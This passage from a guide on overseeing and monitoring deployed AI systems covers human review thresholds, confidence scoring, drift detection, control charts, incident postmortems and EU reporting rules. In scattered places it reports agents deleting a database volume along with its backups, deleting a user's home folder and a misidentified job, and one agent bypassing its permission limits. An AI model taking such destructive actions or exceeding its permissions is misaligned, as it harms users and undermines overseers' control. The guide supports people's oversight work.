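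A judge adds the most when it has information that the first model lacked. Pan, Hong and Xie cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents with no new outside information can't beat a single ideal decision-maker who has the same facts. In practice no model is ideal, so a second check can still correct an avoidable mistake. But if a blurred scan makes a 3 look like an 8, a judge that reads the same scan will probably make the same mistake. Giving the judge the purchase order would help more than switching to another developer's model. If the two numbers only need to match exactly, ordinary code can compare them without a judge.

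The company should therefore use code to check everything it can and ask the judge narrow questions about the rest. It should also occasionally run known bad summaries through the whole live system to confirm that the software holds them back. One such test would have exposed the ordering agent's disconnected gate, as a planted fault exposed the empty checks in Wu's assistant.

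## Which cases should go to a person?

When a rule or a judge holds an invoice, someone has to decide what to do with it. People are slow and expensive, and they miss many mistakes, so a company has to choose which cases a person reviews and whether they do so before or after the output takes effect.

### Approve, escalate or audit

Companies use three main designs. With *full approval*, a person confirms every case before it takes effect. With *escalation*, the system finishes most cases itself and sends selected ones to a person. With a *random audit*, the system finishes everything, and a person later checks a random sample.

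A company can relax human review as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Another Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000.

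These early stages can't show that serious mistakes are rare. Even if the doctors found no errors in the first 100 acne prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule. That rate may be acceptable for Nolla's AI, which can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

A person needs to approve irreversible actions before they happen. If an audit finds a payment to a fraudster the next morning, the money may already be gone. The company should select these cases by the type of action, such as a change of bank details, and not by the model's confidence, because the model may be confident about a careful forgery that is easy to read.

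This rule may create little work, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy appeared irreversible. But such actions are hard to recognise in advance. A company can normally recover from a deletion by restoring a backup, but at PocketOS the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.

### Choosing cases by confidence

For routine cases, a system can give each output a confidence score, accept those above a threshold and escalate the rest. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities that the threshold trades against each other:

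Coverage = accepted cases / all cases

Risk = wrong accepted cases / all accepted cases

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too.

Suppose a system processes 10,000 documents and gets 300 wrong. The company sends the 1,000 with the lowest confidence to reviewers, and these contain 180 of the errors. The other 9,000 are accepted without review (90% coverage), and 120 of them are wrong (1.3% risk). If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, they correct 144 and miss 36, so 156 errors remain in total.

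The table shows what other thresholds might achieve if reviewers still caught 80%.

| Documents escalated | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 120 | 96 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 144 | 156 |
| 2,000 | 225 | 180 | 120 |
| 5,000 | 275 | 220 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 240 | 60 |

Each step down the table finds fewer errors per review. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $20, going from 500 to 1,000 escalations costs $500 and saves $960. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 costs $1,000 and saves only $720, so the company should stop at about 1,000.

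Requiring a person to approve every document would still leave 60 errors, even if reviewers stayed as careful with ten times as many documents, 97% of them correct. If their catch rate fell to 48%, they would correct 144 errors, the same number as if they reviewed only the 1,000 least certain documents with an 80% catch rate.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Of the 1,000 escalated documents, 820 are correct, and if reviewers wrongly change 1% of those, they add about eight errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes review costs and reviewers' mistakes in its formula for choosing a threshold. It recommends measuring how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they change correct ones, but it is a theoretical paper and reports no measurements.

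*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on the impact of an error, the cost of a review and whether a review can help, as well as on how likely an error is. A $50,000 invoice with a 2% chance of error deserves review before a $50 invoice with a 10% chance. If a scan is illegible, a clerk can't read it either, so the system should ask the supplier for a new copy. In the paper's test, where 20% of answers could be reviewed, this ranking did almost the same as ranking by error risk alone on one of the two main measures. It did better on the other, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which errors people can fix.

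### Where does the confidence score come from?

In the example, the least confident 10% of documents contain 60% of the errors. It is hard to get a score that works this well by asking the model how sure it is. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested this at the Singapore bank OCBC, using two models and public collections of invoices and advertising orders. The models' stated confidence had a discrimination of 0.55 to 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. Asking the same question five times and counting matching answers was no better, because the models often repeated the same mistake.

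The researchers then combined other evidence about each value into a score: whether the text was legible, whether the value was in the usual place for that field on similar documents, whether it passed business rules, and whether it matched a second model's answer. The score had a discrimination above 0.9. With errors limited to 10% of accepted fields, the researchers could accept 49% to 72% of fields using this score, compared with 0.1% to 7% using stated confidence.

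A 10% error rate is far too high for payments. With a 5% error limit, the system accepted only 28% of fields from the real invoices. This was a hard test, since the two models read barely half of all the invoice fields correctly. A company with a more accurate model could accept more.

Token probabilities can also work well if developers use the right one. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts digital versions of land registers for the government of Bangladesh. For each field, the software records the lowest probability the model gave to any token, so a single doubtful digit lowers the score of the whole plot number. On the registers' index pages, the first token's probability predicted errors little better than guessing, because the misread digit often comes later.

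If every field on a page scores at least 0.99, the page gets a quick check. In a test on villages outside the training data, 2,702 index pages, or 52.8%, met this threshold, and 19 of them contained an error. A random selection of the same size would have included about 360 pages with errors.

A reviewer checks every page, even those that pass the threshold, and a second person approves every record, because one wrong digit can attach land to the wrong owner. The threshold determines how closely the reviewer looks at a page. This is a useful compromise for a company that can't yet justify accepting outputs without review.

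In five of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the passed pages were fully correct. Munim and colleagues therefore recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that pass.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that looks good on old documents often does slightly worse on new ones. In the land-records study, the lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on one group of villages reached 98.7% on another. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety margin to allow for this drop.

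The company first chooses the highest average loss it will accept, called α, and collects n documents with known answers. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong document and 0 otherwise. The method then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong documents accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 labelled documents and an α of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong documents. The calculation counts the next, unseen document as a tenth error, and 10/1,001 is just under 1%. On average, the next document then has at most a 1% chance of being both wrong and accepted.

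This guarantee requires the labelled and new documents to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. In practice, the new documents must come from the same mixture as the labelled ones. A new supplier, a change of scanner or a fraudster who adapts to the system can break this assumption. The loss must also never increase when the threshold rises.

The method also works with losses of different sizes. The numerator is then the total loss on the labelled documents plus the largest possible loss on one document. If a company has labelled 1,000 documents and one wrong payment could cost $50,000, the second term alone comes to about $50 per document. To get a lower average loss, the company would have to escalate everything or label more documents, so the method is a poor fit for rare, very expensive errors.

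The 1% in the example is a share of all documents. A company may care more about the error rate among accepted documents, but the basic guarantee doesn't cover that rate because it can rise when a stricter threshold removes correct documents. Jin and colleagues use a related procedure, Learn-Then-Test, which runs a statistical test on each possible threshold and limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the target.

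Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the least a company must escalate to meet such a target:

Minimum share escalated = (overall error rate − target) / (1 − target)

To cut its error rate from 3% to 1%, the company in the example has to escalate at least 2% of its documents, or about 202. That number is enough only if every escalated document is wrong. With its imperfect score, the company escalates 1,000 documents and still has an error rate of 1.3%.

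Kotte also ran 16 tests in which he set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted outputs also exceeded the target. He used fairly small open models, but a more capable model doesn't make a threshold valid for different data.

Setting a confidence threshold for human review can go wrong even when all the documents come from one collection. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) studied 13,859 fields that a Claude model had extracted from 800 receipts. Fields from the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together, so they provided only about half as much information as the same number of independent fields would. Using the same fields to train the confidence score and set the threshold can also make the threshold too lenient. With a target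 error rate of 10%, this mistake produced an average error rate of 12.7%, and the rate exceeded the target in 95% of random splits of the data.

Using separate receipts for the two steps brought the average down to 9.6%, with 32% of fields accepted. Almost half of the splits still exceeded 10%, because the guarantee applies only on average. Under a stricter guarantee that treated each receipt as one unit, the system could accept only 6% of fields.

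### Why audit accepted documents?

The reviewers in the example never see 120 of the 300 errors, because the system was confident about those documents. Reviewing escalated cases more carefully won't reveal these errors. A random audit of 200 of the 9,000 accepted documents would find about three of them.

Correcting three errors makes little difference, but the company can use the audit to estimate how many others it is missing. The estimate from one audit is imprecise, because three errors in 200 documents are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. After ten similar nights, the company would have checked 2,000 documents and found about 27 errors, narrowing the range to roughly 0.9% to 2.0%.

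Audits can also reveal when the threshold has stopped working. Suppose a large supplier changes its invoice layout, and the error rate among accepted documents jumps to 5%. An audit of 200 would then find ten errors on average. If the company investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it has an 88% chance of noticing the problem on the first night. It would raise a false alarm on about 2% of normal nights.

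The company can also use the audited documents to reset the threshold, because they come from recent work. Jin and colleagues point out that financial institutions already have to check samples of processed items, including automatically approved ones, so they get a steady supply of new labels.

Sometimes an audit shows that a threshold is too strict. Gurram had three people check accepted fields without seeing the existing labels, and they found an error rate of 1.3%, when the limit was 10%. The automatic labels used to set the threshold had counted some correct values as errors, so the system was escalating more fields than it needed to.

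### How well do people review?

The example assumed that reviewers catch 80% of errors, but the real rate depends on what they review and how often. In its post on auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. They may accept so many because most of the proposed actions are fine, but Anthropic also describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests.

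Some approval requests are hard to judge even when the approver pays full attention. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To catch the mistake, an approver would have had to know whose job it was.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In the experiments described earlier, people followed an AI's wrong advice more often than they overrode it, and paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also describe *anchoring*, in which people agree more with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An auditor should therefore read the amount on the invoice before looking at the system's answer.

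Review can work well when people only need to compare two things. In the land-records study, four operators typed some pages by hand and checked the system's drafts of others, with the scan next to the draft. Checking was about three times faster than typing. After checking, 59 of 60 index pages were fully correct, compared with 56 of 60 typed by hand. If these drafts were as accurate as those in the main test, about eight of the 60 had errors at first, and the operators corrected about seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an 80% catch rate is realistic for this kind of work.

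Professional judgement is harder to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription in the pilot's first five months. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. At least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

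The 97% probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved. The second physician might have rejected some of the approved renewals if they had reviewed those too. The sample was also small, and the physicians reported the data themselves.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky because tests can contain the same mistake as the program, as some of the tests from Wu's assistant did.

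The owner of a background agent can't watch it run, but can still use the other three kinds of oversight: limiting its permissions, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the finished work. The interviews show that developers use these methods, but not how many errors each one catches.

### Should a person approve every action?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents push people out of oversight, partly because people who rely on agents lose practice in the work they are supposed to check. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They recommend designing interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, rotating reviewers, and preserving reviewers' skills. For example, an accounts department could have each clerk process some invoices by hand every week.

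Anthropic's autonomy study argues, by contrast, that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can intervene when necessary. Experienced users let more sessions run without approvals, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

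This evidence shows that people change how they supervise, but not that they still catch as many dangerous actions. Anthropic, which sells the agent, acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The study's finding that 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person is an upper bound, because Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

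Both sides agree that endless approval requests don't produce careful oversight. They disagree about whether a person who supervises less closely will still notice when to step in. Nobody is watching an unattended system, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person can intervene in time only if the software stops before an irreversible action and waits for someone. The company can correct reversible actions later, as long as it audits them while they can still be undone. For example, a quarterly audit is too late if the company keeps old versions of its ledger for only 30 days.

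### What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or decide on public benefits. Ordinary invoice processing would normally fall outside Article 14. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or reverse them.

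Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risk, autonomy and context, so a person doesn't have to approve every output. A batch job that screens job applicants could therefore send only some cases to a person, provided its overseers can understand and change its decisions. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in surveillance footage, where at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

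The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply in December 2026.

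Mitchell and colleagues criticise oversight rules because they barely address whether people can realistically meet them. A company can test its reviewers before the deadline by adding known wrong decisions to their normal work and counting how many they catch.

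## How is quality watched after release?

Suppose the invoice system passes its tests and goes live in April. In June a large supplier changes its invoice layout, and in July the company moves to a newer model. The April tests covered neither change, and no user will complain if the system gets worse. The company therefore has to control its own changes and watch for changes that others make.

### Why does test evidence expire?

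Test results apply only to the configuration and inputs that the company tested. A new model may handle dates differently. If someone renames a field in the supplier database, the lookup may return nothing. An agent checking the expense policy may find last year's version.

A single line in a prompt can lower quality. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls, after several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company then ran broader tests while investigating user complaints, and one showed a 3% drop.

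Conditions can also change without anyone touching the system, which engineers call *drift*. In *data drift*, the inputs change, as with the supplier's new layout. In *concept drift*, the same input needs a different answer, for example because a new tax rule changes how the company must classify a purchase. Concept drift also makes the reference set's answer key wrong, so a system that still follows the old rule will keep passing its tests.

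Providers sometimes change a model without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer their models. Each check requested a single token and its probability, which can shift when the model or the software around it changes. In a little over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two providers they contacted declined to give details, although one said it made changes regularly. Many endpoints don't return these probabilities, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them and costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. Both methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether its answers have become worse.

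The company can run the same 200 old invoices through the system every night to find out where a problem comes from. If the system starts to misread them, the system has changed. If it still reads them correctly while errors on new invoices rise, the new invoices probably differ from the old ones.

### How does a company control its own changes?

*Change control* means that nobody alters the live system without a record, a test and a way to undo the change. The company gives each release one version number that covers the model, prompt, schema, code and tool settings. If the provider offers dated model versions, the company should request one, because the provider may switch a general model name to a newer model without warning.

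Before each release, the company runs *regression tests*, which check that what used to work still does. The tests include the reference set and every invoice that has caused a failure. The company should compare the results invoice by invoice, because a new version that fixes 15 errors and introduces 15 others will have the same score as the old one.

The next step is a *canary release*, where the new version handles a small share of the real work. Suppose the old version misreads 0.5% of invoices and the new one misreads 1%. Using the new version on all 50,000 invoices would add 250 errors a night, but a canary release with 1,000 invoices would add five.

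The small share also makes the fault harder to detect. The company would expect five errors a night from the old version and ten from the new one, but the old version would make ten or more on about 3% of nights by chance. After a week, the difference between 35 errors and 70 would be clear. To avoid reading all 1,000 invoices every night, staff can run both versions on them and, as in a shadow run, check only the disagreements, at most about 15 on a typical night. The company should choose the invoices at random, because a canary limited to one supplier with easy invoices could miss errors that other invoices would cause.

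If the new version does worse, the company rolls back to the old one. This works only if the company kept the old prompt and code and the provider still offers the old model. Rolling back also doesn't repair the records the faulty version has already written, and the company needs a log to find them.

### What should the log contain?

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend linking each task to the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it checked, any human intervention, and the effects outside the system. For one invoice, that means at least:

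- the original file and the time of the run
- the release number and the model version that the provider reports
- the model's raw output, before any code cleaned it up
- the result of every check, including any retry
- the name of anyone who approved or changed the record
- the database entry and payment that followed

The raw output matters because the clean-up code can also introduce errors. If the model returned 1,340 and the ledger contains 134,000, the fault lies in the code that handles decimal points. A simple way to test the log is to pick a payment from last month and try to explain it from the log alone.

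The log should also account for every item. If 50,000 invoices arrived, the accepted, held and failed ones must add up to 50,000. A job that never started writes no error message, so a separate program should raise an alarm if the job doesn't report that it has finished. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant that Wu studied, three separate alarms also failed, one because a quiet-hours filter had silenced even the emergency channel. Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on the component it watches.

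### What replaces user complaints?

Four signals can take over much of the work that complaints do in a chatbot.

| Signal | Invoice example | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels on a random sample | A clerk rereads 500 invoices | A day or two | Rare faults |
| Reconciliation with other records | The supplier's statement shows a different amount | Weeks | Errors involving suppliers that send no statements |
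| Later corrections | Someone changes an amount in the ledger | Days to months | Errors that nobody finds |
| Distribution of outputs | Empty due dates jump from 1% to 12% | Minutes to hours | Errors that leave the overall pattern unchanged |

The distribution of outputs is the fastest and cheapest signal to collect because it doesn't require known correct answers for comparison. After every run, the company can count empty fields, repeated amounts and held invoices, and measure the length of summaries.

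Such counts can also reveal problems that accuracy scores miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which an agent system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its starting level. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless habit that began with GPT-5.1. The company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often, and no failing evaluation revealed it. A regular count of unusual words would probably have shown the trend early.

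A change in the distribution can also have a harmless cause, such as a busy December, so the company still needs labels to know whether the error rate has risen.

### How does a control chart work?

An error rate measured on a sample varies by chance, so someone has to decide which increases to investigate. A *control chart* compares each day's rate with a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed.

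Suppose a system sorts 50,000 customer complaints a day, its normal error rate is 2%, and experts label a random 500 of its outputs each day. The usual limit is three standard deviations (written as sigma) above the normal rate:

Upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 3.9%

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of labels. The limit corresponds to 19.4 errors, so 20 errors trigger an alarm. On an ordinary day, the experts would find about ten. Chance alone would produce 20 or more errors about once every 320 days, so the company would investigate about one false alarm a year.

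If the true rate jumps to 5%, the chart has an 87% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. It detects smaller increases much more slowly. If the rate rises to 3%, the experts find 15 errors on an average day, and the chance of finding at least 20 is about 12%. The alarm takes about eight days on average, during which the system makes around 4,000 more errors than usual.

The chart is slow because it forgets each day's result. Fifteen errors on one day are unremarkable, but 15 errors every day for a week are not. A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) adds up the excess:

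New sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's errors − 12)

The company subtracts 12 because it lies between the 10 errors it normally expects and the 15 it wants to detect. On normal days, the subtraction pulls the sum back towards zero. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches 12. If the experts find 14, 17, 13 and 18 errors on four days, the sum goes from 2 to 7, 8 and 14, and the alarm sounds on the fourth day. The first chart would not have raised an alarm, because no day had 20 errors.

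With these settings, the cumulative-sum chart produces about as many false alarms as the first chart but detects a rise to 3% in four to five days on average. The first chart is slightly faster when the rate jumps to 5%, so it makes sense to use both.

Both charts depend on the experts' labels. If the experts take five days to return them, every alarm comes five days later, and a rise to 3% causes another 2,500 errors in that time. If the experts notice only half of the errors, the company sees a rise from 2% to 3% as a rise from 1% to 1.5%. The first chart then takes about 13 days to raise an alarm, even with a limit recalculated for the lower rate. A change in the share of errors the experts notice can hide the problem completely. If the true rate rose from 2% to 3% while that share fell from 90% to 60%, they would report a steady 1.8%.

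The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often come in clusters, such as those caused by a batch of bad scans. Pan, Hong and Xie analysed monthly reports from four companies testing self-driving cars. At two of the companies, the number of times the cars left autonomous mode varied two to three times as much as it would if the events were independent. If the variance of the complaint errors were twice as high, the limit would have to rise from 20 errors to 24 to avoid frequent false alarms, and small changes would take even longer to detect.

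### How quickly do real services notice a problem?

Standard monitoring is good at detecting failures that produce an error, which *FailureAtlas* (2026) calls "loud" failures. A dashboard that shows only error codes and response times can miss silent failures, such as a server reporting success when it has used a cheaper model.

Microsoft's automatic monitors were less reliable for generative AI than for its other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services, and automatic monitors detected the rest. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

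Part of the difference may come from the services' age, since almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. The kind of failure also mattered, because in 14.5% of the severe incidents the service ran without an error but returned bad output. Chen and colleagues note that users often had to report such cases.

In a second study from Microsoft, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), monitors detected about 74% of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025. Detection appears better in this study, but all 156 incidents came with an error code, and monitors detect that kind best.

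Neither study reports how long detection took, but Ranganathan and colleagues give the time from the start of an incident until engineers contained it. A quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to one model went to the wrong type of server. Users started complaining early that month, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late August. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September.

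Anthropic had run benchmarks and used canary groups. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A canary group is also a weak test for such a rare fault, since only about eight in 1,000 requests would have been misrouted. Privacy rules slowed the investigation further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

Anthropic's account of Claude Code in spring 2026 follows a similar pattern. The table shows four faults from the two accounts.

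| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Code repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| The 25-word limit reduced coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

User complaints prompted both investigations. The bug that caused the lost reasoning had gone unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

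OpenAI had the same experience with its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that users complained for weeks around the release of a new model in September 2025, while the company's main product metrics looked normal. The team found several small faults and no single large one. The small faults included slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A better feedback command helped by letting engineers trace a complaint to the exact machine that had produced the answer. In July 2026, user reports again led to an investigation, this time into a model that had deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model had deleted the user's home folder by mistake, usually while running with full access and no sandbox.

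Users probably catch a smaller share of faults than these cases suggest, because companies seldom publish a postmortem about a fault that a monitor caught within minutes. Still, the cases show that large AI companies with extensive tests can miss a loss of quality for days or weeks. A customer that runs only overnight jobs benefits from other people's complaints, but it also needs its own labels and nightly test set, because chat users and programmers may never notice a fault that affects only invoices.

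### How does a failure become a lasting fix?

Engineers use a routine called a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS). Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout and the invoice system reads the order number as the amount. The company records the cause, uses the log to correct every affected entry, and adds a rule that the amount must match the line items. It then adds several of these invoices to the regression tests and checks that the errors have stopped in live use.

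Fixing a mistake in one place often doesn't prevent it elsewhere. In Wu's assistant, a script failed because it lacked one line of code. Wu fixed it, but two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. Wu then started turning such lessons into written rules, and some of the rules into programs that scan all the code. None of the mistakes covered by a scan had recurred by the end of the study, although some scans were only a few weeks old.

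The company also has to confirm that it fixed the right thing. While investigating a failed backup, Wu repaired a real fault in the ownership of some files, but that fault was unrelated to the backup, which kept failing. Another repair, meant to stop a silent failure, made 20 scripts quit halfway through without a warning.

A few days without a rare fault are weak evidence that a repair has fixed it. If the order-number error affected 1% of invoices, then by the 3/n rule the company would need about 300 invoices without the error after the repair to rule out the old rate.

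New checks mainly prevent repeats of earlier failures. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The 2026 faults arose elsewhere, in Claude Code's settings and prompts, and users were again the first to notice the decline. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every prompt change, and a waiting period and gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

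### Who has to report an incident?

Companies that use AI have different reporting duties from those that develop the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A company doesn't take on this duty just by using such a model to process invoices.

The Act calls a company that uses an AI system in its work a *deployer*. Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. A company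 that develops its own high-risk system is also its provider, and Article 73 normally gives it at most 15 days to report a serious incident. Article 26 follows the same delayed timetable as the Act's rules on human oversight, so deployers don't yet have these duties in December 2026.

Ordinary invoice processing isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require a company to report 250 wrong amounts. Other laws may apply, whether or not AI caused the problem. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Breaches include losing or altering data as well as leaking it, so the rule could cover an agent that deletes a customer database. Banks and insurers must also report major IT incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience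 Act.

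## What do companies do in practice?

Few companies can afford every check described so far, so they have to choose. The study of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues, cited earlier, gives the broadest evidence of what they choose. A few companies and government departments give more detailed accounts, mostly about software.

### How do teams keep deployed agents under control?

Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

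| Finding | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People evaluate the output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A model judge evaluates the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| Rules evaluate the output | 42% | 31 survey responses |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews |

Respondents could name more than one evaluation method, and about 12 of the 16 who used a model judge also had people check the output. With 31 answers, even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share that relies on people to check output could plausibly be from 57% to 86%.

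Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal benchmark (a reference set) and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons of two versions in live use. The other five built their own benchmarks. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data took months, and participants in Singapore's pilot had similar trouble.

Many teams make up for limited testing by restricting the agent. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers fix the sequence of steps in advance, and the model decides only how to carry out each one. Six teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which an engineer has to make. Three teams use sandboxes. For example, a code migration agent changes and tests a copy of the code, and the changes go into the real code only after automatic checks pass. Only one team lets its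 agent explore freely, and that agent works in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

One team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee who uses it. The team reports that the agent can still bypass these restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

A team also can't tell from a fixed workflow whether the result is good. The agent that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, but the team learns about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals. If insurers took two weeks to reply and the agent prepared 100 requests every working day, a new fault would affect about 1,000 requests before the first refusal arrived. The team therefore has a model score each output, sends the doubtful ones to experts and checks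 a sample of the rest.

The study can't show that these restrictions made the agents reliable. The researchers looked for agents that had reached users, so they would have missed a team that used the same restrictions and failed. They started with their own professional contacts, found many survey respondents through events and a course connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and interviewed mostly teams in the Americas. The results are also old for this field, since the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models can carry out much longer tasks, so a ten-step limit may already be less common.

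### Why do the n8n templates include so few people?

Pan and colleagues found that people check most of the agents in their survey, while the n8n study found an approval step in fewer than 3% of public templates. Both results can be right because the studies counted different things.

If someone published the agent that writes bug reports as an n8n template, it would count as sending output to an external action without human approval, because it posts a message without asking anyone. In the survey, the same agent would count as relying on people, because an engineer reads the report and decides what to do. The engineer's decision happens outside the software, so the template wouldn't show it.

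The 74% includes expert checks of answers during development as well as approval, so it could count a team that used human evaluation before release and then let the agent run alone.

The systems also differ. People publish templates for strangers to use, so they have little reason to include an approver from a particular company. The surveyed practitioners described systems with real users. About half of those systems serve a company's own employees, who can easily report a bad answer. An agent that investigates outages is also likely to get closer supervision than a workflow that labels emails.

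Neither study measures how often a person checks an output before it takes effect. To find out, researchers would have to follow a sample of outputs through companies and record who looked at each one and when.

### How does Spotify check its background agent?

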